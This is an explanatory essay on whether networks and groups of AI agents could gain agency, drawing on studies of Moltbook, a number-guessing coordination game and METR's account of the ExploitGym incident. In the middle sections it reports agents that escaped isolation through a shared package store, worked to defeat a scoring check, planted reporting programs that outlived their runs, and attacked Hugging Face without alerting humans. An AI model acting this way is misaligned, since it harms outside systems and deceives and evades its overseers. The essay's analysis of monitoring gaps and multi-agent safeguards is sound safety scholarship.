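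Similar systems exist on networks that have a single owner. In 2013 Google described the private network that joins its data centres. A central program collects requests for capacity from competing services, ranks them by importance and divides the capacity accordingly, so an urgent task can displace a routine copy of old files. This is close to what the basal ganglia are thought to do, which is to use a common measure of urgency to allocate a limited resource. Google's system works because Google owns every router and can decide which services' needs matter more.

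So parts of the internet have most of the forms of control described here. Private networks have central selection, botnets have command from outside, and the companies that run networks have decision procedures. Senders that share a link also restrain each other slightly, as scouts do, because each slows down when the others fill the link. But the senders end up dividing the link, whereas scouts keep signalling until they settle on one site.

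The internet's common protocols let its parts exchange data without making them pursue anything together. The claim that the internet lacks channelled control is therefore correct, and better supported than the claims that it lacks memory and learning, since the records already exist and routers can learn in simulation. Ordinary growth is also least likely to supply this condition, because every new network comes with an owner who has a separate budget and customers. A large part of the internet could still come under common control if a few companies bought enough of the others. A network united in that way would begin with its owners' goals, much as Google's central program moves files between data centres because Google wants them moved.

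## Networks of AI agents: whether they supply what the internet lacked

AI agents may not need a central program like Google's to act together, because they can read each other's messages, divide up work and change their plans. If they can also remember and learn, a group of them at the edge of the network could meet all three conditions for agency, even though the network itself does not.

### Where an AI agent keeps its past

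A language model produces text using billions of numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts text or attempts tasks, and a training program adjusts the weights to make good results more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A working agent also has a context, which is the text it can currently take into account, including its instructions, its reasoning so far and the results of the tools it has used. The context has a limited length, and the next run starts without it unless it has been saved. Many agents therefore write notes in files and reread them later.

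Suppose an agent buys flour for a bakery, and the supplier it picks delivers three days late. The agent can avoid that supplier while its context includes a record of the delay. In a new run with the same weights and an empty context, it will probably pick the same supplier again. But if the agent writes "often late, use the mill" in a file and reads it before every order, it can still be buying from the mill next year.

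| Place | Persistent memory? | Individual learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They last and affect every action, but they hold the results of training, not of what this agent has done since | During training, when the results of attempted tasks change them |
| Context | No, because it ends with the run | Only within the run |
| Files | Yes, if the agent reads them before it acts | Yes, if they record results and change later choices |

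If learning is a lasting change in behaviour, the bakery's agent has learned from its mistake, although some researchers reserve the word "learning" for changes to the weights. Notes are a limited way to learn because the agent has to find the right one, and a skill such as playing the violin is harder to write down than a fact.

Developers also train new models on records of what earlier models did. This changes the weights, but the bakery has to wait for the next version, which reflects the work of many agents and the developer's choice of what to reward. In the two large groups of 2026 described below, the agents could learn from their contexts and stored text, and the people who studied them report no change in the weights during the work.

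A single AI agent can therefore have persistent memory and some individual learning. It also has a simple kind of channelled control, because it selects its actions one after another through a single stream of text. A claim that a group of agents has these features collectively needs separate evidence.

### Millions of agents on a forum

Moltbook is an online forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) report in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that it has about 2.6 million registered agents, compared with 25 in a well-known simulated town and about 65,000 on an earlier social network for AI programs. Moltbook's agents can also keep their own memories. If connecting many agents were enough to produce a shared mind, or even shared habits, Moltbook would be a good place to look for them.

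Li and colleagues converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects lie close together. They then tested whether agents learn from votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of ten, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether the next ten posts moved towards the popular ones. Their measure was

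NP = Δ(unpopular) − Δ(popular)

where each Δ is the change in distance from one block to the next. If an agent's distance from its popular posts fell from 0.30 to 0.25, and its distance from its unpopular posts rose from 0.30 to 0.34, NP would be 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09. A positive score means that the agent is giving readers more of what they liked.

The real scores clustered around zero, and randomly shuffling the votes barely changed them. Conversation made no difference either. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later ones were no closer to that post than expected for a random post from the same day. Change was smallest among the agents that posted most.

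No lasting leaders appeared. After the first few days, the best-connected accounts held a much smaller share of the forum's attention, and the top accounts changed from day to day. The researchers also posted questions asking agents to name influential users or representative posts. The answers didn't converge, and some referred to things that didn't exist. Li and colleagues blame the absence of a "shared social memory".

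That diagnosis is plausible, because Moltbook stores posts as a library stores books, and nothing makes agents consult them before acting. But the study didn't compare Moltbook with a similar forum that had a shared memory, so it can't show that the lack of one explains the result. The agents may also have had no reason to care about votes. And an agent could learn a useful trick from a conversation but keep posting about the same subjects, and this measure of meaning would miss that.

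Somebody sets up each agent on Moltbook, chooses its model, writes its first instructions and can tell it what to post, although Li and colleagues write that no human users take part in the interaction. The security company Wiz reported in February 2026 that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, and that the forum had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI program. These findings don't establish what share of the posts people prompted, but a count of agents clearly overstates the number of independent participants. Li and colleagues conclude that what an agent posts seems to depend on its model or its first instructions, which also suggests that the purposes on Moltbook came mostly from outside it.

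### Ten agents and a hidden number

Moltbook's agents had no common task. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave small groups of agents a common task, a number-guessing game, and measured whether they became more than a collection of individuals. Each agent picks a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know the size of their group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

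Suppose the target is 53 and ten agents all reason identically. When they all guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. When they all guess 6, it is 60, which is too high. They can go back and forth like this forever. To win, some of them must hold still while others move:

7 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 53

Human groups solve the game by falling into roles of this sort. The game is harder for copies of one language model, and larger groups do worse. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8 per cent. At that rate, a group of 15 has about 0.37 (0.92¹²) times the odds of a group of three.

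In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first only explained the game. The second gave each agent an invented person's name, occupation, personality and values. The third kept these personas and also told each agent to think about what the others might do and how its own guess would affect the group.

One of Riedl's measures resembles phi in that it compares a whole with its parts:

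S = I(V at t; V at t+1) − Σₖ I(Xₖ at t; V at t+1)

V is the group's error, its total minus the target, and Xₖ is agent k's guess. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive if the group's present error predicts its next error better than the summed contributions of the separate guesses do.

Two lamps show how this works. Let V be whether they match, with equal chances at the start, and suppose that at each step someone randomly flips both switches or neither. Whether the lamps match never changes, so V predicts its own next value perfectly, which is worth 1 bit. Neither lamp alone helps predict that value, so S = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. Now suppose instead that the lamps always match and never change, and let V be whether they are on. Each lamp alone predicts V perfectly, so S = 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. A group whose members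 all do the same thing can thus score below zero. A positive score doesn't require intelligence or communication, since the lamps in the first example have neither.

Riedl's groups scored above zero overall under all three instructions, even after he allowed for trends over time. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of games. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce.

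The instructions changed how the agents coordinated. Agents with personas differed more consistently in how they guessed, and telling them to think about the other agents increased these differences. The combined guesses of three agents carried significant information about the group's next error only when the agents had that second instruction. The best pair's guesses already contained most of this information, so the groups had well-aligned pairs but little structure beyond that.

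Riedl describes the groups with the last instruction as integrated and goal-directed. This seems generous, because they didn't win significantly more often than the others. Groups did better when their members were both aligned and different, but this is only a correlation. The last instruction may have helped indirectly by making members complement each other more, but his estimate of this effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

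Three other capable models gave broadly similar results. A small one mostly stayed stuck in the back-and-forth, and Qwen3 sometimes reasoned about the other agents in endless loops. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's work as a way to test whether a group's emergence is genuine. That is a sensible use, but a positive score should not be treated as a sign of agency. The experimenter set the groups' only goal, and one added instruction was enough to change how they pursued it.

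### A message board that nobody planned

Much larger groups of stronger models have since coordinated without any such instruction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a practice program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into this way, so many agents had an impossible task and searched for other ways to pass. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they found that a store of software packages they all used also let them leave notes for each other.

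METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reconstructs what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack that broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. METR estimates that this model ran about 95 per cent of the agents involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, ran the rest.

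METR's counts are more reliable than its explanation of why the agents acted. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. AI programs had to do most of the reading, and METR warns that these programs may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR bases its statements about what an agent believed or wanted on the agent's written reasoning and later actions, which don't show that the agent felt anything.

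### What the board remembered

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget asked for its notes, and PHASEONE10841 sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer read that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of software, so it decided not to inspect it again. It went on to organise hundreds of other agents. The file was a memory in the full sense because the newcomer would have acted differently without it.

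The board also kept messages that agents no longer remembered. The machines they ran on sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages in place. Some agents began to back up their notes on the board. Others prepared small programs that would report to it after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. These reports eventually revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scoring program. No agent could have learned this alone, because each one stopped when it submitted its answer.

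The group sometimes learned from a result that no member could have learned from alone. One agent volunteered to test whether it could trigger a reset deliberately, and then went silent. Its run had ended, so it learned nothing from the mistake. Within minutes, other agents had posted warnings not to repeat the test, and agents were much more careful about such experiments afterwards.

Useful habits spread too. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. A few hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, had the same idea because the main list had become too long. About eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within minutes a different agent had inspected it and copied the idea. By 13 July the board held more than 19,000 entries that used mailboxes.

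But the board also preserved errors. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task, but they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They spent days working on ways around this check. OpenAI had not set one up, and METR thinks the agents could have passed simply by submitting the code. Submitting it would have tested their belief, but an agent stopped running when it submitted and never learned its score. Although the board gave the agents plenty of memory, they got very little of the feedback they needed to learn.

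The model's weights may also have carried forward a tendency, learned in training, to look for other agents in shared places. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 12 May left a note in the same kind of package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. Two days later, agents whose model had trained during the period of the earlier board found a different way to leave notes and built a new one. The agents' surprise when they found the new board suggests that they had no explicit record of the earlier one, but they could have had the tendency without such a record. Neither report establishes that this happened.

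### Assignments, vetoes and volunteers

PHASEONE10841's successor became the board's most prominent organiser. METR estimates that it sent about a fifth of all assignments on 9 July, and that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point worked on a task it had originated. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5 per cent because it was less active and other organisers had taken over, so the group did not depend on a single leader.

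The agents also developed ways to stop each other, somewhat like the honeybees' stop signals. They marked shared files with an "owner" and posted the words HOLD and VETO. In one case, a team's file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate looked up how another agent had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and left the new version alone. In another case, an agent that had gained access to someone's email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for data. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, so the first agent sent nothing.

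These customs often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead. Another complained that many agents were ignoring a hold, and a third found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold. After two agents mixed up their identities, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

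When a way into Hugging Face opened up on 11 July, the group changed direction quickly. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, and over 90 per cent of them joined the attack. AI programs then classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
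|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they had nearly identical problems and drew the same conclusion, not because an organiser told them to. Honeybee scouts do the same when they all need a home. Most of the agents were also copies of one model. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because the reader and writer had the same weights and similar tasks. Companies trying to coordinate on the internet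 have neither nearly identical problems nor a shared model.

### Where the goal came from

OpenAI gave the agents their original goal of solving their tasks, and everything else seems to have followed from it in steps. An agent with an impossible task looked for another way to pass. A method that worked on every task would help all the agents, so they pooled their efforts to find one. They thought Hugging Face might hold information about the scoring program, so they attacked it.

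The two accounts differ slightly on the last step. OpenAI writes that the agents expected to find models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scoring program, since many were already sure their tasks had no legitimate solution. In either case, the agents carried out the attack to pass a test that OpenAI had set.

Nobody at OpenAI chose that method, and the agents often wrote that it was outside their instructions. One acknowledged this but argued that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". METR searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. An assigned goal can therefore lead a group of agents to do things their owner would have forbidden, which makes the agents very different from the infected machines in a botnet.

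A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. METR did not investigate this, but it reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so OpenAI's training methods are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### One agent or twelve hundred

Each AI on the board was an agent, at least in the sense that it adjusted its actions according to what they would achieve. It is harder to say whether the group was also an agent, with a goal that went beyond its members' goals.

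The best evidence that the board acted as an agent comes from agents that gave up their own chances to help the others. Several experiments could succeed only if an agent risked failing its own task, so organisers sent "recruiters" to find volunteers among agents with little computing budget left. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated because stopping early would end its own attempt, but it agreed after others urged it on. An observer could have predicted such choices by assuming that the board as a whole wanted information, but not by assuming that each agent wanted only to pass its own test.

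Many of the volunteers had little to lose, however. They believed they had already seen the secret code in a way that would disqualify them, and the agent with the large budget reasoned that its chances might be close to zero. Another agent, which had proposed reporting back after submission, still thought it would probably pass. It estimated that its experiment carried more than a 10 per cent risk of failure and deleted it minutes before submitting, putting its own success ahead of the group's interest.

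The causal definition of agency suggests an experiment that nobody ran. Suppose OpenAI had convinced every agent on 9 July that the scoring program checked only the code. If the agents wanted only to pass, they would have submitted their codes and stopped, and the collective projects would have ended within hours. If the group had a goal of its own, some agents would have stayed to expand its tools and access. Most would probably have left, since nearly all the agents that joined the attack gave the scoring program as a reason. A few might have stayed, because METR found agents that wrote about making the whole community more capable, or that built tools they didn't need for their own tasks.

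The group also couldn't keep itself going. It backed up its notes and maintained its tools, but OpenAI had started every member. At about 01:30 on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main organisers of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended them. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The group lost so many other members at the same moment that this isn't a clean test of whether it could replace its leaders. By the self-maintenance view, though, a group is a poor candidate for an agent if it can't recruit new members when its old ones stop, as companies routinely do by hiring.

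For about four days, the agents on the board had a shared memory and could learn a little from each other's failures. Most of them could also turn to a single project within hours. This was a weak and temporary form of collective agency, and its goal was still mostly the sum of its members' goals. But it was much more than the internet's routers have ever had, and it arose in a part of the network that OpenAI had designed to keep the agents apart.

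## How AI agency could arise: by accident, by addition or by design

People who predict that a network will become an agent disagree about how much humans will have to do. Some expect growth alone to be enough. Others expect the internet to one day lack only a single component of an agent, which somebody will then add. The least mysterious view is that people will build agents on purpose and connect them, as they are already doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared a message board that nobody had planned, but OpenAI had built all the agents that used it.

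### Growth alone

Vinge's 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* listed several ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than ours. In one of them, large computer networks "and their associated users" wake up. His version includes people, so it doesn't support the idea that routers and cables could wake up by themselves.

The usual argument that a network could become conscious relies on an analogy with physics. Water molecules follow simple rules at every temperature, yet water abruptly turns to steam at its boiling point. If intelligence emerged from connected neurons in the same way, an engineer could make a thinking machine by connecting enough artificial neurons. The computer designer Danny Hillis (1988) called this a "seductive idea". The idea is attractive because nobody would have to understand intelligence before building it.

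Networks do have thresholds of this kind. In 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out what happens when someone adds links at random between a huge number of points. If c is the average number of links per point and S is the share of points in the largest connected group, then

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is below 1, the only solution is S = 0, so the network consists of tiny fragments. At c = 1.5 the largest group contains 58 per cent of the points, and at c = 2 it contains 80 per cent. A small increase in links joins most of the network together, although the individual points do not change.

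Connection appears at this threshold, and the internet has always had it. Anyone who expects agency to appear at some higher threshold needs to explain why extra links would make routers consult old records, learn from their results or follow a common plan instead of separate ones. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the science writer Damien Broderick doesn't expect the telephone network to come alive at a critical density, however many switches it has, though he thinks AI programs on fast machines might. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* presents emergence as more plausible, and suggests that machine learning spread among the internet's data, apps and sensors may be creating the right conditions. But people add machine learning to the internet, so this isn't simply growth in the parts it already has.

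The evidence so far counts against the growth theory. The internet has become worse at acting as a whole as it has grown, and the agents on Moltbook did not converge either. The theory would be worth reconsidering if routers belonging to competing companies changed their behaviour together, the change lasted and served the whole network to the owners' disadvantage, and no engineer, software update or contract could explain it. Without evidence of this kind, the chance that the internet becomes an agent merely by getting bigger seems close to zero.

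### One missing ingredient

Bostrom asked in 2014 whether the internet could become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He accepted the objection that machine intelligence is hard to engineer and so unlikely to arise by chance. In the version he thought more plausible, many people spend years improving search programs, data formats, software agents and the protocols through which these agents interact, producing a system with abundant computing power that lacks one crucial ingredient. Adding that ingredient could make the system "blaze up with superintelligence".

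The passage is about intelligence, and a system could become far more intelligent without acquiring goals. Bostrom also discusses networks of people, and *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, lists the internet among the human networks that might become superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the guide to his next chapter, such a collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and neither change requires the collective to have goals.

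To become an agent, the internet would need to gain channelled control, because better memory or learning alone would only help each router serve its own operator. But a program can't take control of routers that belong to competing companies unless the companies agree or somebody breaks into them.

An AI agent could bring memory, learning and control with it. If it gained access to enough computers, it could use them as a person uses tools. The network would then be part of the agent's equipment, and the internet itself would not have become an agent. Bostrom more or less accepts this, since he writes that his scenario converges with the ordinary path to superintelligence through AI.

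The cauldron image is still useful because it separates the time needed to accumulate resources from the time needed to use them. Data centres take years to build, but copying a program to them takes hours. An agent that arose after they were built could therefore gain power much faster than one that had to wait for the hardware.

The most relevant evidence is about who can direct the machines. This route would become more likely if several large companies gave one program authority over their networks, or if agents began obtaining computing power without their owners' knowledge. It would become less likely if companies kept their agents' records and permissions separate, so that taking over one company's machines wouldn't help an agent take over another's.

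### Services or agents?

Agency by design depends on whether people choose to build agents at all. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI could remain a collection of services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a contract or designing a chip, and then stops. Suppose a government is planning a railway. One service proposes routes, another estimates costs and a third checks the geology, while officials decide what to build. Each service might do its task better than any human expert without having the goal of getting the railway built.

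Drexler extended this to AI research. Designing, training and testing a model are also tasks, so services can do them, and progress can accelerate without any system rewriting itself. If one of the services can develop new services on request, the collection can eventually do almost anything people ask, so general ability doesn't require a general agent. Individual services can meet the memory and learning conditions, but people keep control of the overall course of action.

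The argument shows that agents are unnecessary for many purposes, but people may build them anyway. Drexler knew this, and wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated", in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post itself objects that anyone with safe and highly capable AI could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent.

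The writer Gwern Branwen had set out the main objection three years before Drexler's report, in his essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He was answering an earlier proposal to build only AI tools that advise people. The owners of such tools want better results, and Branwen gave two reasons why agents would provide them. A tool is slow because it has to wait for a person to approve each step. An agent can also choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time, so it can learn more than a tool that must work with whatever it is given.

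The economic argument is easy to put into numbers. Imagine a shop whose AI program decides on refunds and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. If an employee's review costs 50 pence per decision and catches every mistake, it is worth paying for only when

0.01 × L > £0.50

where L is the loss from one mistake. The shop should therefore let the program act alone whenever a mistake costs less than £50. If the program improves until it is wrong only once in a thousand decisions, the threshold rises to £500. Better AI thus gives owners a reason to remove people from more decisions, even if nobody has a preference for agents. Review would still pay for a bank transfer of a million pounds, so some tools should remain tools. RAND has modelled the economic effects of two extremes, one in which AI only assists people and one in which agents work autonomously and replicate themselves. The refund calculation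 suggests a mixture.

Events have mostly supported Branwen on this point. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AGI isn't just a technology* recalled that OpenAI opened a language model to outside programmers in June 2020. Within a few weeks, according to the commenter, someone had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it act autonomously. Access to the live internet came next, followed by start-ups devoted to building agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. It also makes the stronger claim that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its example is an OpenAI model that left its test environment to repair a broken test. The model showed initiative in pursuing an assigned task, but this doesn't by itself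 show that it had a lasting goal.

Branwen's argument about learning has held up less well. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting in the world, and developers turned them into agents afterwards. However, this makes agents easier to build, because a company can add a loop, some tools and a file for notes to an already capable model.

Design is the only one of these routes people have already taken. How independent the agents will become is still uncertain. Long-term budgets, bank accounts and permission to start other agents would increase their independence. It would decrease if insurers refused to cover unsupervised decisions, or if evidence showed that bounded services do the same work as cheaply.

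### General ability from many specialists

Agents that people design one at a time could combine into something nobody designed. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI on its own.

Their example is a financial report that none of the four agents involved could have produced alone. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find company filings and market news. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results.

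Companies have a financial reason to connect specialised agents, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks when a cheaper specialist is good enough. Common protocols make it easier for agents to find and delegate tasks to each other. The network will stay sparse and grow slowly if connecting agents remains awkward, but its abilities could increase faster than its safeguards if connecting them becomes almost effortless.

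A better coordinating program could also produce a sudden jump in what the network can do. Suppose ten specialists have one skill each. A coordinator that can assign each task to only one specialist can handle ten kinds of task. One that can combine two skills can handle up to 10 + 45 = 55, and one that can combine three can handle up to 10 + 45 + 120 = 175. Many of these combinations would be useless, but the network would gain the rest without any improvement in the specialists. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might form without a coordinator if agents can buy skills from each other.

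Nobody may notice when a patchwork AGI emerges, since there is no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. These groups could include people. If agents set the objectives and hired humans only for specialised or physical jobs, the researchers would still count the group as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

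Part of their case is already out of date. They wrote that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it would complete tasks that take a person that long about half the time. As single models improve, they need less help from other agents. The argument from cost still holds, because a company won't pay for the best model to sort its invoices.

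A patchwork with general ability would not automatically be an agent. If it only produced reports on request, it would be much like Drexler's collection of services. Tomašev and colleagues note that it might instead resemble a corporation, which can have goals distinct from its members', or a market, which can achieve things that no single trader could. A patchwork easily meets the memory and learning conditions because its parts already have both. Whether the whole becomes an agent depends mainly on control, and on whether its goals would persist if users stopped making requests.

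On this route, therefore, people design the parts, but the whole arises by accident. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such networks by whether people create them deliberately or they arise spontaneously, and by whether their boundaries with the human economy are open or sealed. The default without intervention is an unplanned network with open boundaries, in which AI agents take part in the existing economy.

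### Safeguards for groups of agents

Testing every agent separately is not enough, because agents that behave well alone may behave badly together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two delivery robots fail to coordinate if each waits for the other at a doorway. They are in conflict if both try to take the last charging point. Pricing programs collude if they keep the prices of rival shops high. The report also lists seven factors that raise the risk, including "emergent agency". The other factors matter too, because a group can fail without acting as a single agent, as the robots at the doorway do.

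Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, each with its own difficulties.

| Layer | Examples | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled boundaries, deposits that misbehaving agents lose, automatic halts | Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world |
| Requirements for each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop it | Work that it has delegated to other agents may continue |
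| Monitoring | Searches for sudden gains in ability or unusually close groups | Agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Powerful people or agents may capture the enforcing body |

Market rules can make agents pay for harm they cause to others. For example, if many agents share a database, an agent that fills it with repetitive summaries would make every search slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the new material's similarity to what is already stored, so an agent whose contribution is 95 per cent redundant would pay a lot. They also recognise that safety checks take time and computing power, which puts careful agents at a disadvantage. To offset this, they propose a safety certificate for which customers would pay extra, though they admit that a complex task's risks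 are often hard to estimate in advance.

The four layers provide strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses a certain danger 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all four miss it with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that they all rely on the same register of agents' identities, and that somebody can corrupt it in 1 per cent of cases, disabling every layer. The overall chance of failure rises to about 1.01 per cent, roughly a hundred times as high. Tomašev and colleagues want a central register of this sort, so protecting it would matter more than adding a fifth layer.

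Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can observe messages between agents more easily than reasoning inside one model. That is plausible when agents use the channels provided. But OpenAI's agents turned a software store into a message board, and pricing algorithms have learned in simulations to keep prices high without exchanging any messages. Many of the proposed measures don't exist yet, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows how well they would work together.

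### Harm without an agent

The argument that the internet lacks memory, learning and control is a good answer to the fear that it will become conscious or self-directed just by growing. The argument is less reassuring about the possibility that somebody might add what is missing, and it offers no reassurance about botnets or about AI agents whose designers have already supplied all three.

It also can't show that a network without agency is safe. That would require a further premise, that serious harm comes only from agents. With H for serious harm and A for agency, the premise is

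H → A

and one clear counterexample is enough to refute it.

One example is the "flash crash" in American stock markets on 6 May 2010. Share prices were already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close when they fell by another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

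In September 2010 two US regulators published a joint report on the crash. They found that at 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large American companies. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of all trading in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

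This rule created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. If this raised the volume to 30,000, the program would try to sell 2,700, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

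The exchange disputed the emphasis on one seller, saying that the fund's sales were less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running and that more than half of them came as prices were rising again. The economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later concluded that high-frequency traders had not started the crash but had made it worse. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and placing deceptive orders, but some economists doubt that he could have had much effect on such a large market.

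None of these explanations requires the market to have had a goal. The programs followed their owners' instructions, and the damage came from how they interacted. The lack of channelled control is reassuring if one fears a single hostile mind, but here it was part of the problem. The pause helped because it briefly made everyone do the same thing. Tomašev and colleagues worry about similar crashes among AI agents, which can act at almost no cost, and suggest automatic halts and tiny taxes on the agents' transactions.

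### A slow loss of influence

A harmful process with no agent behind it can end within minutes, as a flash crash does, but it could also last for decades. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI.

Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons why economies and governments serve people. The first is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The second is that economies and states depend on human work, which they consider more important because it operates even when nobody is trying to influence anything. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and wages and other payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A café sells coffee to people because they have money, and most of them have money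 because somebody needs their work.

If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Wages will then provide less of people's income, so what people want will have less effect on what the economy produces. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the process.

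People might become richer while this happened. Suppose the economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 and people's income rises from 60 units to 100. They can buy more than before, but their share of total income has fallen from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In what they call absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss of control as unintentional and stresses that no single agent or event causes it. The process would probably involve many AI agents that remember and learn, since they would be doing the work, but it doesn't require them to share a goal or disobey anyone.

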